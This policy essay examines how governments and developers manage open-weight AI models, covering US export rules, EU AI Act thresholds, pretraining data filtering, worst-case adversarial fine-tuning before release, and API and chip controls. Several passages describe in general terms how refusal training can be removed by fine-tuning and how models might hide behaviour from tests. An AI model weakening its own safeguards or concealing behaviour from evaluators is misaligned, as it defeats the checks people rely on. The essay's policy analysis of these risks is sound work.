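The United States has never required a licence for open releases in general. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act. The NTIA judged releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines.

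A US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the rule's reach. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the category for model weights.

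In 2026 the debate turned to American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that these models are widespread in the American economy, that much of their use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner. The committees' main recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models companies run.

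The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which then cost billions to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that uses Qwen to answer customers can test another model and switch without replacing physical equipment. Switching is much more expensive for a company that has spent millions enhancing its base model, as Cursor did with Kimi. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, a risk that remains even when a company runs the weights on its own machines.

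The administration has looked for measures short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement limits and security warnings among the options under discussion in July. The Commerce Department had also examined putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not done so by October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

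*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would cost companies less than a ban but might also discourage harmless uses. Neither measure would affect a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

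### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation, unless the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires their providers to also assess risks, report incidents and maintain adequate security.

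Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The modifier then has to document only the modification. The table applies this guideline to three projects, using the rough compute figures given earlier.

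| Modification | Share of the original compute | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore's extra 200 billion tokens for Llama | About 1% | No |
| The training that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1 | About 5% | No |
| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 300% | Yes |

For Kimi K2.5, the threshold is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.7 million of compute at the price assumed for Composer. The hobbyist and the team with $1 million would stay well below it. Composer 2's total is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Cursor would probably also have to meet the duties for systemic risk if it offers the model in Europe.

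The guideline exempts small modifiers from paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek's RL raised the AIME score by 62 points for about a twentieth of the base model's cost. A handful of examples can be enough to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could lower its threshold, since it calls the figure indicative, but any compute threshold low enough to catch such changes would also catch almost every harmless fine-tuning project.

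### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can also release a model that never learned certain things. Outsiders with the weights can remove other safeguards, but they would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filter used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then checked them. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

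The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

That is a large improvement, but training on 300 million tokens would cost only about $130 at the price Huynh gives for Qwen3 8B. An attacker would also have to find that much suitable text, which is probably the harder part. The study does not show what a well-funded group could achieve with more data, or whether much larger models could infer missing facts from related science.

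Filtering also protects less when a model can search. In the study, filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find such information itself. Filtering would also deprive legitimate disease researchers of some help. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons, because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers all use the same knowledge of code. Moonshot nevertheless cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

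### Attacking a model before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model with RL on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on security contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

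The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. The biology version was at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

Testing a worst-case version of a model is much better than testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests, since outsiders will undo that training. But the test covers only the methods and budget the developer has at the time, while the weights stay public as methods improve. For example, a worst-case test of GPT-4o with the public methods of mid-2024 would have missed most of what OpenAI later got out of the same base model, because reasoning training was not yet public. Developers therefore need a safety margin between the test result and the level they consider unacceptable.

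Another weakness of comparing new models with existing open ones is that small increases in risk can add up. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher on a dangerous task than the best one available, each can truthfully call the added risk small, but together they have added 10 points. A fixed limit would avoid this, though a company that respected it might find that a less careful competitor had already passed it.

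### Controlling access through an API

A government can also use the control that an API gives the provider. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

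Foreign customers lost access to two models for 18 days through no fault of their own. The government could correct its decision, whereas it could not have undone a release of weights. But the episode gives foreign companies a strong reason to prefer weights they can keep.

Smaller restrictions have drawbacks too. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents customers from editing the conversation history in some ways, to make distillation harder, but an honest developer may want to edit that history, for example to shorten a long agent session. Fine-tuning APIs need even closer supervision, because customers can use them to weaken a model's refusals, and checking every dataset costs the provider money.

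### Hosting and computing power

Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home, so hosting companies can check who is using it. They can refuse suspicious customers or report them, as API providers do. These checks work only if most hosts take part, because a refused customer can try another host or rent a server with eight B300 chips. They have no effect on Qwen3.6 27B, which runs on a gaming graphics card.

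Governments have more influence over large training runs. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. The 32-billion-weight pretraining run described earlier, which needs 3.2 million chip-hours, would take about 175 days on that many chips. Below that limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to serve Kimi K3 to many users or fine-tune smaller models, but not enough to pretrain a leading model quickly.

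The rule will also burden legitimate buyers. Morrison Foerster reports that it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

How much the rule slows Chinese developers depends on enforcement and on China's own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict controls, including an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would double America's lead over China in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how fast China expands chip production.

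Less computing power would delay the next open models, but a shortage of chips is also one reason Chinese developers release weights. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing how fast open models improve than at ending open releases.

### Keeping methods secret

A laboratory can keep its training recipes secret without government approval, but secrecy rarely delays competitors for long. OpenAI kept the recipe for its first reasoning model secret, yet DeepSeek matched the model within months and then published its own method, which nobody can now withdraw. China's draft exempts technology already public in papers, and American export rules generally exempt published research too.

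Stopping publication would hurt newcomers such as Arcee, which rely on public papers, more than leading labs, which can run their own experiments and hire people who already know the results. It would also hinder researchers who look for faults in training methods. For dangerous capabilities, it makes more sense to withhold a few details, such as the data for training a hacking agent, than to keep general advances secret.

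### The open-weights letter and the case for holding back

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups and public institutions build on strong models without pretraining one or paying frontier prices for every task. More companies can then compete in hosting, chips and applications as well as in models. Customers can keep their data, adapt a model and move it elsewhere, so they depend less on one provider.

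The signatories admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or be stolen. They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions", which they think would push innovation abroad.

Many signatories have a direct interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, Fireworks hosts them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did, even though both keep their most capable models closed.

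Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of releasing the weights of some future models could outweigh the benefits, partly because a developer can't take the weights back if a danger appears later. They suggest other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as staged releases and special access for researchers and auditors.

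The letter's case is stronger for models no better than those already public. The public models can't be recalled, so one more release adds competition and choice but little new danger. It also gives customers control that an API can't fully replace, as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have discovered.

The case for withholding a model's weights is stronger when the model has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. Defenders need the same ability, as the signatories argue, but a developer can give software makers and hospitals access first. Releasing the weights would give the ability to defenders and attackers on the same day, and attackers may act before users have installed the fixes. The risk that someone steals a closed model is a good reason to improve security, but it doesn't justify releasing the weights.

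Delaying a model's release achieves less when other developers release similar models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model five months later, the delay has given defenders five more months while keeping users waiting for access. That is worthwhile if software makers use the time to fix flaws, but mostly wasted otherwise. A staged release, with API access and outside tests before the weights are released, suits this situation well because the developer can extend each stage if it finds a problem.

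A longer delay would require the United States and China to restrain their developers together. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. Neither is an agreement on model weights. The October draft from Beijing would make most open releases easier to license than installing a model on a foreign customer's servers.
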